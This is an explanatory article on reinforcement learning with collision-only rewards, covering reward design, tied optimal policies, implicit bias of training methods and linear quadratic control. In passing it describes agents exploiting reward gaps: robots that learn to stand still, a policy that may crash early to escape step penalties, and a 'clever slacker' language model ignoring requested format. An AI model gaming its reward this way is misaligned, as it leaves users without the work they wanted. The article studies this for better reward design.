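# Training on collision avoidance alone: what a safety-only reward leaves undecided

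## What does a collision-avoidance reward ask for, and what does it leave out?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a higher score. Engineers have used the method to train simulated cars, ships and mobile robots, and collisions are among the events most often penalized. Under a safety-only reward, the score drops when the machine hits something and stays at zero otherwise, so speed, comfort and even reaching the destination don't affect it. Researchers described this problem as early as 1991, for a simulated robot that could have earned a perfect collision score by never moving.

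### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner (the agent, in the field's vocabulary) lives through a sequence of steps. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping condition such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

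G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A policy meets different traffic on different runs, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average of G over many episodes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the quantity it maximises.

Many training methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 at the end of a task is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting a reward for arrival therefore creates a mild preference for speed, even if the designer never specified one. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they compare rewards for driving. They treat the undiscounted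 sum as the correct way to specify a task that comes in episodes, and discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm.

Training takes many episodes and the early ones go badly, so most of it happens in a simulator, a program that computes the roads, the other traffic and the agent's sensor readings. One popular driving simulator is CARLA, which is open source and built on a video-game engine. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA.

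### A navigation reward, term by term

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a driving reward with most of the usual parts. The reward subtracts 10 for a collision with another vehicle and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It adds 25 for completing the drive, a small amount for each bit of forward movement along the route, and a further amount for staying close to a desired speed. A comfort term penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting.

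Collision-avoidance rewards often include a separate term for time. Larsen, Barlaug and Rasheed (2024), in *Variational Autoencoders for Exteroceptive Perception in Reinforcement Learning-Based Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated ship with a penalty of 1000 for a collision and a penalty of 1 for every step of the episode. The ship also earns a path reward, which is the product of its speed as a fraction of the maximum, how well it points along the path, and how close to the path it sails. This product can reach 2, so a ship at full speed on its path gains a net 1 per step. A ship at rest has a speed factor of zero and loses 1 per step, even in open water, where standing still is safe.

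*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most designers add the terms up, with or without weights, and they generally choose the weights by trial and error. When Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards, all eight teams that described the process had tuned them this way until the car drove acceptably.

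Take away everything except safety, in its simplest form, and what remains is a single rule:

r = x if there is a collision, and 0 otherwise, where x is a negative number

Abouelazm and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance reward as the simplest safety component of a driving reward. Used alone, it is a safety-only reward. It is attractive because a simulator can detect a collision by checking whether the car's outline overlaps that of anything else, and because hardly anyone disputes that collisions are bad. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash.

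There is no such agreement on comfort. The industry standard that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss measures vibration in the passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, which makes it impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. Progress has no standard definition. When a reward contains several terms, someone also has to decide how large the collision penalty x should be relative to the other terms. A collision-only reward doesn't require this decision, because policies rank in the same order whether the penalty is 1 or 1000.

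The simple rule is a crude measure even of safety. Abouelazm and colleagues object that it penalises a low-speed scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and that it scores a near miss the same as a wide berth. Some designers therefore grade the penalty. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets the collision penalty at 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second, so it ranges from 500 at a standstill to 36,500 at the top speed of 6 metres per second. A graded penalty measures harm better, but it still doesn't measure anything else about the journey.

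### The robot that had to be paid to move

In an early case from the University of Sheffield, Prescott and Mayhew's *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991) describes how they trained a simulated three-wheeled robot, the "sprite", to move around a walled area five metres square without hitting anything. The sprite sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle along three rays, one straight ahead and one 60 degrees to either side. After a collision, it continued the run by backing up a little, turning and setting off at a random angle, or by restarting elsewhere if it had no room to do so.

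Prescott and Mayhew combined a penalty for collisions with a reward for forward velocity, which was highest at a chosen speed, though their abstract mentions only the collision signal. They added the second reward because they saw that with the penalty alone, the best strategy would be "to remain still or to stay within a small, safe, circular orbit". They also started the sprite with a policy of moving forward everywhere, and set its initial estimate of future reward to the highest value attainable, since a learner that starts with high estimates is slower to settle into a mediocre routine.

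With these additions the training worked. Over ten runs, the average distance between collisions rose from about 0.9 metres before training to 47.4 metres after 50,000 steps, and the average speed more than doubled, to just below the target. The sprite sped up because it was rewarded for speed, so the experiment is no evidence that avoiding collisions produces useful movement by itself. The reward also contained no destination, and the sprite learned smooth, fast, aimless paths.

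### Four ways to leave a term unoptimised

Few published rewards are as minimal as the one Prescott and Mayhew rejected. More often, something the designer wants beyond safety, such as arrival, speed or comfort, has no influence on the learned policy. The reward may have no term for it, the term's weight may be too small, training may never reach the situations where the term takes effect, or the designer may measure it only in evaluation.

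The simplest way for a reward to leave something undecided is to have no term for it, and this is common. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose driving rewards leave out comfort altogether. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward with three terms: 1 for coming within two metres of the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision, and minus 0.75 for leaving the road. Discounting aside, a car that lurches to its goal gets the same reward as one that drives there smoothly.

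A reward can also include a term that has almost no effect. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a motorway reward with a weight of 20 on collisions, 0.5 on the squared deviation from the desired speed and 0.01 on squared changes of speed. The hardest braking available to the car, 2 metres per second in one second, incurs a penalty of 0.04 under the last term, one five-hundredth of the collision penalty. The 0.01 weight is deliberately small so that the car remains free to overtake. The weight on desired speed needs more care because, according to the paper, too small a value makes the car crawl or not move at all.

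Whether a reward for making progress is too small depends on the other terms in the reward function. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps the penalty for straying from the lane modest because with a harsher one the car tends to wait for the episode to end.

A generous reward term that the agent never collects is harder to spot. The robot in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023) earns 200 for coming within 0.25 metres of its target and loses 20 for a collision, which the program registers when a distance sensor reads less than 0.12 metres. If neither happens in 500 steps, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If a robot still moving more or less at random never gets close enough to the target to receive the 200, its experience consists only of 0s and −20s, and the best strategy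 it has evidence for is to avoid collisions until time runs out. For as long as that lasts, the robot is training on a collision penalty alone. Larsen and colleagues gave their ship a reward at every step partly because of this worry. They assumed, without testing it, that a reward arriving only rarely would be infeasible in episodes so long and with so many ways to fail.

Finally, designers may report a quality in their results but leave it out of training. Delavari and colleagues find that CARLA studies report route completion, lane deviation, completion time and average speed alongside collision rates. A study can report any of these even if its reward has no matching term. Among eight papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, most compared their trained policies by measures other than the return. Reporting a completion time does not change the policy, though it may lead the designer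 to revise the reward and train again.

### Indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a general warning about terms omitted from a reward. Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

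Their robot is rewarded for the task but not for safety. A safety-only reward has the opposite omission, and the same argument applies in reverse. An agent that maximises it will accept any loss of task quality for a tiny reduction in collision risk, such as an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a scrape. Two equally safe courses of action earn the same reward, even if only one of them gets the job done. Knox and colleagues give a milder example from driving, in which a reward for progress that omits the passengers' experience may produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently.

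They rightly treat a missing term as a warning sign rather than proof of a fault, because another term may still encourage the behaviour indirectly. *The One RING* (2024) describes a navigation policy for indoor robots of many shapes and sizes, trained without any collision penalty. The robots still learned to avoid collisions, since bumping into things wasted time and the reward penalised every step. The step penalty was only a partial substitute, since adding a penalty of 0.1 per collision cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free runs from 46.9% to 60.6%. A collision-only reward has no second term that could encourage the robot to complete its task.

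### A delivery robot with four plans

For example, suppose a delivery robot has a 100-step episode in which to carry a parcel to its destination. The reward is −1 for each step with a collision and 0 for every other step. Rewards are not discounted, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

In the delivery example, the episode runs its full length even after a collision, and the return is minus the number of collisions. Many CARLA studies instead end the episode at a collision, and this choice can change what the agent learns. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, one version of the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate when collisions ended the episode. The reward also penalized every step, so the policy may have learned to crash early to avoid further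 penalties.

The robot chooses among four plans:

| Plan | What the robot does | Parcel arrives | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stands still for the whole episode | Never | None |
| Circle | Drives round an empty area for the whole episode | Never | None |
| Detour | Takes a longer, clear route | After 20 steps | None |
| Direct | Takes the shortest route | After 10 steps | 1% |

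Prescott and Mayhew foresaw that their sprite might wait or circle. The other two plans both deliver the parcel, and a dispatcher might hesitate between them because one takes ten fewer steps per trip but collides once in every hundred trips on average.

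## Why are so many different policies equally good under such a reward?

The highest possible return under a collision-only reward is zero, and any policy that never hits anything reaches it. In the delivery example, waiting, circling and taking the detour all return 0. The direct route causes one collision in a hundred trips on average, so its expected return is 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01. Training that maximises this reward will therefore discard the direct route, even though the dispatcher would like to save ten steps. The other three plans score equally, although only the detour among them delivers the parcel.

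### The optimal set

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R. The optimal set consists of every policy that no other policy beats:

Π*(R) = { π : J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every policy π′ }

For the robot, this set contains Wait, Circle, Detour and every random mixture of them, such as tossing a coin each morning to choose between Detour and Wait. A policy that goes direct with probability p has an expected return of −0.01p, regardless of how likely it is to choose each of the other three plans. Policies with a perfect score can therefore deliver all of the parcels, half of them or none.

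The set is much larger if the robot chooses its movements step by step. If it always has at least two safe actions, there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) collision-free sequences of actions over 100 steps, and all of them have a return of 0.

The same problem arises outside collision avoidance. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, studied programs that answer questions from tables and receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. One question asks which nation won the most silver medals, and the correct answer is the USA. A program that looks up the most gold medals also produces "USA", as does one that picks the nation ranked first, so both receive the same reward as a program that looks up the most silver medals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the plain expected return depends only on the total probability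 of success, not on how a policy divides that probability among the successful programs.

Theorists who want to speak of "the" optimal policy need a rule for breaking ties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes one in its mathematical model of an AI with a faulty objective. All the possible distributions of outcomes are numbered in advance, and the agent takes the lowest-numbered one among those that maximise its reward. The numbering is unrelated to what the designer wants. An actual training run has no such list, so features of the training method determine which of the tied policies the agent learns.

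The more the tied policies differ in what the reward omits, the more the designer can lose. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains run straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if one makes an unnecessary turn, and at 0 if both turn and crash. In the paper, the AI agrees with people about the three safe settings but values the crash at 1. A collision-only reward has the opposite fault, because it ranks the crash last but scores the three safe settings equally. Maximising it prevents the crash but could produce an outcome worth 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4.

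That is a much milder failure than the one Cross and colleagues call catastrophic, in which every way of optimising the faulty objective drives human value to its minimum. They add that an objective that is not catastrophic in this sense can still leave people short of the best outcome, depending on the optimiser, and this is true of a collision-only reward at the junction.

### A small error and a large change in behaviour

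Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses how slight changes in the reward affect the optimal policy. Xu wrote the paper with language models in mind, but the mathematics covers any agent that maximises a discounted return. The analysis starts from the optimal value of an action, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards.

These values are stable under small changes to the reward. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ, their optimal values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because the differences add up to at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so changing the reward by up to 0.001 per step changes the values by at most 0.1. The delivery example has no discounting, but its 100-step limit means that a change of up to δ per step changes a return by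 at most 100δ.

The choice of action is less stable. Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward as long as each situation has a single best action, and continues to have one under all nearby rewards. Where two or more actions tie, the policy can change abruptly. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε and leaves the other values unchanged. Xu then solves the Bellman equation, which relates an action's value to its immediate reward and the best value available afterwards, for a reward function that would produce the altered values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ), and under it the chosen action is the only best one. Since ε can be as small as one likes, arbitrarily small changes in the reward can change the policy.

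Randomising among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If a policy chooses evenly among m tied actions, the same change shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability. For the robot's three tied plans, that is two-thirds, because the policy goes from choosing each plan a third of the time to always choosing the same one.

Errors in learned values have the same effect as changes in the reward. Many training methods estimate the value of each option with a neural network, and the estimates are never exact. Suppose two training runs each make one error of 0.001:

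| Plan | True return | Estimate in run A | Estimate in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | **0.001** | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | **0.001** |
| Direct | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

After run A, a robot that takes the plan with the highest estimate will never move, but after run B it will deliver every parcel. An error of 0.001 is small for this problem, since an engineer who measured the direct route's collision rate by driving it 1,000 times would typically be off by about 0.003.

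Errors of this size don't affect safety. The direct route is 0.01 worse than the others, so it can't have the highest estimate if every estimate is within 0.005 of the truth. The designer also gets no warning from the training record, since the policies from both runs earn a return of 0.

Xu's theorem shows only that some arbitrarily small change will flip the policy, and many changes won't. For instance, doubling the collision penalty leaves the robot's three plans tied at 0. The theorem also concerns exact optima, which training only approximates. But approximation introduces small errors that can decide a tie, so real training is no safer in this respect.

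### What a missing term costs

Xu also asks when a policy that is optimal for an incomplete reward must fall short of what the designer wanted. The true reward is the training reward plus a missing component:

R_true = R_train + R_missing

Suppose a policy is optimal for R_train and has some chance of reaching a situation where another action is also optimal under R_train. If taking that action once and then returning to the policy earns more of the missing reward than following the policy throughout, then the policy is strictly worse under R_true than the best available policy. The agent could have done better under R_true without lowering its training score.

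Xu calls such an agent a "clever slacker". The paper's example is a language model that is rewarded only for correct answers and ignores the format the user asked for. A correct answer in the right format would have scored just as well in training.

Suppose the missing component for the delivery robot is a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel. The result applies directly if the robot commits to a whole plan at the start. The detour gets the same collision reward as waiting, plus 1 for the delivery, so waiting is strictly suboptimal.

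If the robot decides step by step, the result no longer applies. Taking one step along the detour and then going back to waiting doesn't deliver anything. A single step would help only if the robot were right beside the destination, and a robot that always waits never gets there. Waiting is still a poor policy. Xu's conditions are enough to prove a loss, but a policy that doesn't meet them can be just as bad. If the missing reward were for each metre of progress instead, the conditions would be met at the first step.

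Some policies in the optimal set are still good ones. If the reward also adds 1 for delivery, the detour scores 1 and the direct route scores 0.99. A training run that happened to produce the detour would have found the best policy under the full reward, even though its training reward did not favour delivery.

### Qualities that compete with safety, and qualities that don't

So far the omitted quality, delivery, has been free to vary because the robot could deliver without extra risk. In general, how the reward affects an omitted quality depends on whether that quality competes with safety, has no bearing on it or contributes to it.

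In a crowded street, driving faster is less safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimiser whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If driving slower always reduces risk and the reward doesn't penalise slowness, the best policy slows the car to a stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. People are better off with more of any attribute, but every attribute uses up limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy for what people want, which covers only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those rises. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles down,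 every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value.

To prove this, suppose the robot has finished optimising the proxy, but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to improve an attribute the proxy covers. The proxy would rise, so the robot had not finished optimising.

The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a numerical example. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, neither of which can go below 0, and let the limit on resources be 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value of a state is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that pursues happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. A world that started at 3 and 3 therefore falls in value from 6 to 4.25, while one that started at 2 and 2 rises from 4 to 4.25, even though it loses all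 its beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second, more alarming theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth objects that omitted attributes often can't fall that far. In the example, the loss stops at 4.25 because beauty can't fall below 0. Likewise, a car can't go slower than stationary, and the owner of a parked delivery robot loses the deliveries and little else.

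Neth therefore proposes a more modest condition for harm. Optimising a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition holds when a firm replaces a working van service with a robot that never moves. It does not hold if the firm had no deliveries to begin with, in which case the firm loses only the price of the robot.

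A collision-only reward doesn't fully fit the model. The proof assumes the robot can always raise the proxy by giving up something else, but this reward is at its maximum once there are no collisions. The detour already has none, so giving up the delivery can't raise the reward, and waiting earns the same reward as the detour.

Even a small risk would break this tie, however. If the detour carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision, its expected return would be −0.0001 and it would no longer be optimal. Every remaining optimal policy would wait or circle, leaving the parcel undelivered. Most traffic is more like this version of the example, because few journeys are free of risk. A trained policy might still take the detour by chance, since the difference of 0.0001 is smaller than the error of 0.001 that decided between the plans earlier, but better training would make this less likely.

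The model also assumes that every attribute draws on the same resources, but many qualities of a journey have nothing to do with collisions. The circling robot can go clockwise or anticlockwise. A car alone on a wide, straight road is equally safe whether it brakes gently or in jerks. The reward doesn't push such qualities towards an extreme or keep them fixed, so a passenger may get a smooth ride from one training run and a rough one from the next.

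Other omitted qualities contribute to safety, so a collision-only reward teaches some of them indirectly. A car will learn to keep to its own side of the road when there is oncoming traffic, but on an empty road it earns the same reward for straddling the centre line. It will also learn to leave a gap to the vehicle in front, but only one large enough to avoid a crash, which may be smaller than a passenger would like. The indoor robots in *The One RING* had a similar overlap in the other direction, since avoiding collisions saved them time.

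The effect of speed on safety depends on where the car is. Driving slowly lowers the risk of a collision in a crowded street and makes no difference in an empty yard, but it can raise the risk on a motorway, where faster traffic comes up from behind. A policy trained on the same collision penalty in all three places might crawl through the street, drive at any speed in the yard and keep up with the traffic on the motorway. A designer who saw only the motorway runs could easily conclude that the car had learned from the reward to make progress.

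Adding a reward term for every quality does not guarantee good behaviour either. Neth notes that a proxy can cover everything people care about and still weigh those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which proxies that depend on every attribute can be catastrophic.

### How discounting and survival bonuses change the ties

Discounting and a bonus for staying safe, both common features of rewards, can each change which policies are equally good in a collision-avoidance task.

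With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty of 1 shrinks to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if the collision is 10 steps ahead, and to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if it is 100 steps ahead. An agent that can't avoid a collision therefore scores better by delaying it. A designer may want this when the delay gives other road users time to react, but the score improves even when the delay helps nobody. Two collisions 100 steps ahead carry a total penalty of about 0.73, so a policy with both outranks a policy with a single collision 10 steps ahead.

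Discounting also gives a late start a higher expected return when the journey itself is risky. Suppose the direct route's 1% risk all falls on its fifth step. A robot that sets off at once has an expected return of about −0.0095. One that stands still for 85 steps first has an expected return of about −0.0040, and its parcel arrives after 95 steps instead of 10. Without discounting, both would have an expected return of −0.01. But discounting does not separate plans that have no collisions, such as waiting, circling and the detour, because zero multiplied by any discount factor is still zero.

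A survival bonus is a small positive reward for each step without a collision. Whether it matters depends on when the episode ends. Take a bonus of 0.01 per step, with no discounting:

| Plan | Return if the episode always lasts 100 steps | Return if the episode ends on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circle | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detour | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Direct | 0.99 | 0.09 |

In an episode of fixed length, the bonus doesn't affect which plan is best, because every collision-free plan collects it 100 times. If the episode ends when the parcel arrives, the robot loses the bonus for the remaining steps. The detour then collects 20 bonuses and waiting collects 100, so the bonus breaks the three-way tie in favor of the two plans that never deliver the parcel. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because waiting still earns five times as much as the detour.

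*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related problem, in which a reward function gives some reward for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In its main example, the goal carries a large reward, but an agent that pursues it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate step earns a modest reward indefinitely, and even if that reward is small, the policy with the highest average reward never moves on to the goal.

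## What decides the behaviour when the reward does not?

When several plans earn the same return, the training procedure determines which one the robot follows. A training method's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. Researchers have studied it mostly in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) describes it as far less understood for learned control. Which plan the robot learns can depend on the network's initial weights, the situations the learner happens to visit, any bonus for randomness or penalty for departing from an existing policy, and which behaviours the network represents easily.

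### How a policy gradient treats a tie

A policy gradient method lets the robot act and then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with high returns become more likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, adjusts the weights after each episode in proportion to the return. Under the collision-only reward, an episode without a collision has a return of 0, so it doesn't change the weights. Once the robot has stopped using the direct route, training has no further effect, and the robot keeps whatever mixture of waiting, circling and detouring it has reached.

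If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a collision, each safe episode makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did. When every plan still in use is safe, these adjustments cancel on average, because raising the probability of one plan lowers the probability of the others. They may not cancel over a small number of episodes, so the policy can drift by chance from one mixture of safe plans to another.

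The tie is less neutral while the direct route still has some probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses among outcomes with a softmax, the standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities. The advantage aᵢ of outcome i is its return minus the policy's current average. They show that under exact gradient ascent on the scores, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

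d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

In the delivery example, the average return is −0.01 × p_direct, so every safe plan has the same advantage, 0.01 × p_direct. For the detour and waiting, this gives

d/dt log(p_detour/p_wait) = 0.01 × p_direct × (p_detour − p_wait)

When two plans both avoid collisions, the one that is already more likely gains on the other, whether or not it delivers the parcel. Suppose the initial weights give waiting a probability of 20%, circling 10%, the detour 30% and the direct route 40%. By the time the direct route has fallen to 1%, the detour has risen to about 74%, with waiting at 19% and circling at 6%. If waiting had started at 30% and the detour at 20%, waiting would have reached 74%.

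Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a single outcome is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation supports this only while some worse option has a positive probability. If all the options that still have a positive probability are equally good, their advantages are zero and the drift stops. In the delivery example, the direct route's probability never quite reaches zero, so the drift continues but keeps slowing, and a real training run would probably end with a mixture.

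Their experiments do show strong collapse. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a common policy gradient method put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds that the diversity of a model's answers keeps falling during policy gradient training when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

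Other update rules don't amplify an early lead. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) study a simple method in which one component estimates values and another adjusts the policy. They prove that it is biased towards optimal policies with high entropy, which spread their choices widely, even though it includes no entropy bonus.

Their policy update is a form of mirror descent. In its usual form for probabilities, mirror descent multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends only on the option's estimated value. If the estimates are exact, tied plans get the same factor and keep their starting odds. From the same start as before, the robot would take the detour half the time, wait a third of the time and circle a sixth of the time. Switching from the earlier update rule to this one could therefore reduce the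 share of parcels delivered from about three-quarters to a half without any change to the reward.

### Directions that training never visits

Training can only respond to what happens during training. A robot that tries the direct route 50 times has about a 60% chance of never colliding (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If it never collides, all four plans appear tied. Razin and colleagues study a related problem, in which the learner never visits some situations, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly.

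The setting is linear quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The state x is a list of numbers, such as how far a machine is from its target in each direction. It changes at each step according to

xₕ₊₁ = Axₕ + Buₕ

Here A describes how the system moves by itself, u is the control and B describes the control's effect. The policy is a matrix K that sets the control from the state x, with u = Kx. The cost is the sum of the state's squared distances from zero over H steps, so a good controller brings the state to zero quickly.

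Razin and colleagues don't penalize control effort, and they assume that the controls can move the state in any direction. They train only from starting states that don't span the state space, so some directions can't be made by combining those states. A controller is optimal in training if it sends each of these starting states to zero in one step. Its response in the remaining directions can be anything, so infinitely many controllers are optimal.

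The two-dimensional case shows which optimal controller gradient descent picks. Let A and B both be the identity matrix, so the system stays where it is unless the controller moves it. Let K have first row (a, b) and second row (c, d), and suppose training always starts from (1, 0), on the first axis. The first step leads to (1 + a, c), so every controller with a = −1 and c = 0 is optimal, regardless of b and d. The values of b and d matter only off the first axis. For example, a start at (0, 1) leads to (b, 1 + d).

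Gradient descent starts with all four numbers at zero, so at first the state simply stays at (1, 0). The gradient depends on how a slight change in each number would affect the cost:

- Changing b or d has no effect, because both multiply the second coordinate, which is zero throughout the episode.
- Changing c moves the state slightly off the first axis. The cost rises with the square of that small distance, so its slope at c = 0 is zero.
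- Changing a moves the state along the first axis and does have a slope.

The first update therefore changes only a. The state remains on the first axis, so the same reasoning applies to every later update. With a small enough step size, a approaches −1 while b, c and d stay at zero, so the controller never learns to act on the second axis.

How much this matters depends on the value of d. With a = −1, b = c = 0 and a five-step episode, three equally optimal controllers behave as follows:

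| d | Cost from (1, 0), used in training | Cost from (0, 1), never used | What happens from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | Reaches zero in one step |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | Stays where it is |
| 1 | 1 | 1,365 | Doubles its distance at every step |

Gradient descent from zero produces the middle row. If d had started at 1, with b and c at zero, the slopes would still have been zero and d would have stayed at 1. The final controller behaves on the second axis as it did with its initial weights.

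Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if training starts from zero, the controller applies no control in directions at right angles to every state encountered during training, no matter how many updates it receives.

### Systems that move through more of the space

The result changes if the system moves between the axes by itself. For example, if A swaps the two coordinates, the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) without any control. An episode that starts on the first axis then visits both, and the first gradient update improves the controller's response on both.

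At the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use, one update makes the controller optimal from (1, 0). In a ten-step episode, the same update also cancels 10/12 (about 83%) of the motion from (0, 1). Learning then stops, because the state now goes from (1, 0) straight to zero and never visits the second axis. From (0, 1), the remaining squared error is (2/12)², or 2.8% of the error without control. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a system that cycles through D axes in episodes of H steps, the remaining error is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² of the uncontrolled error, so longer episodes bring it closer to zero.

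In supervised learning, when a linear regression has many perfect fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The same rule does not always hold in the control problem, where the optimal controller with the smallest weights does nothing on the second axis. In the swapping system, gradient descent picks a different optimal controller.

The two examples are extremes, so Razin and colleagues also analyse systems with random matrices A, which usually move a state through the whole space. They prove that a single update gives some improvement in unseen directions on average. The proof requires a tiny learning rate, so the guaranteed improvement is only about 1.5 parts in a hundred billion for five dimensions and five steps. In 20 experimental runs of that size, though, controllers for random and cycling systems typically improved substantially in unseen directions,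 while controllers for the identity system didn't improve at all.

Razin and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks that controlled a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. An untrained network usually outputs controls near zero, so early in training both machines fell through states lower than their training starts. After training, the networks performed almost perfectly from lower starts they had never trained on. By changing the training objective, Razin and colleagues produced other networks that did well from the training starts but badly from the new ones. For the quadcopter, performance also varied with how far a new start was from the training starts.

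### Why an effort cost can settle the matter

Adding a penalty for control effort can reduce the infinite set of optimal controllers to one. If effort is penalised as heavily as distance, bringing the state to zero in a single step is no longer optimal. In both the identity system and the swapping system, the optimal controller cancels about 62% of the motion at each step.

In the swapping system, the state therefore keeps alternating between the axes as it shrinks towards zero. A poor response on either axis would raise the training cost, so only one controller is optimal. In the identity system, the state shrinks along the first axis and never leaves it. The response on the second axis doesn't affect the cost, so infinitely many controllers remain optimal.

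Razin and colleagues prove both results for episodes that never end. They also tested a finite version of the cycling system, starting training from several random controllers. The trained controllers were almost identical, with no two more than 0.000027 apart. A comfort term that penalises hard braking or steering works like an effort cost, so these results suggest that it may determine how a car behaves in the situations the trained policy passes through, but not elsewhere.

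### Inheriting the habits of a reference policy

Many training runs start from an existing policy, often one learned from human examples, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's choices. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

expected return − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

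where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each plan y to zero gives

G(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where G(y) is the plan's expected return. Rearranging, log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + G(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every plan. Taking exponentials gives

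π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(G(y)/β)

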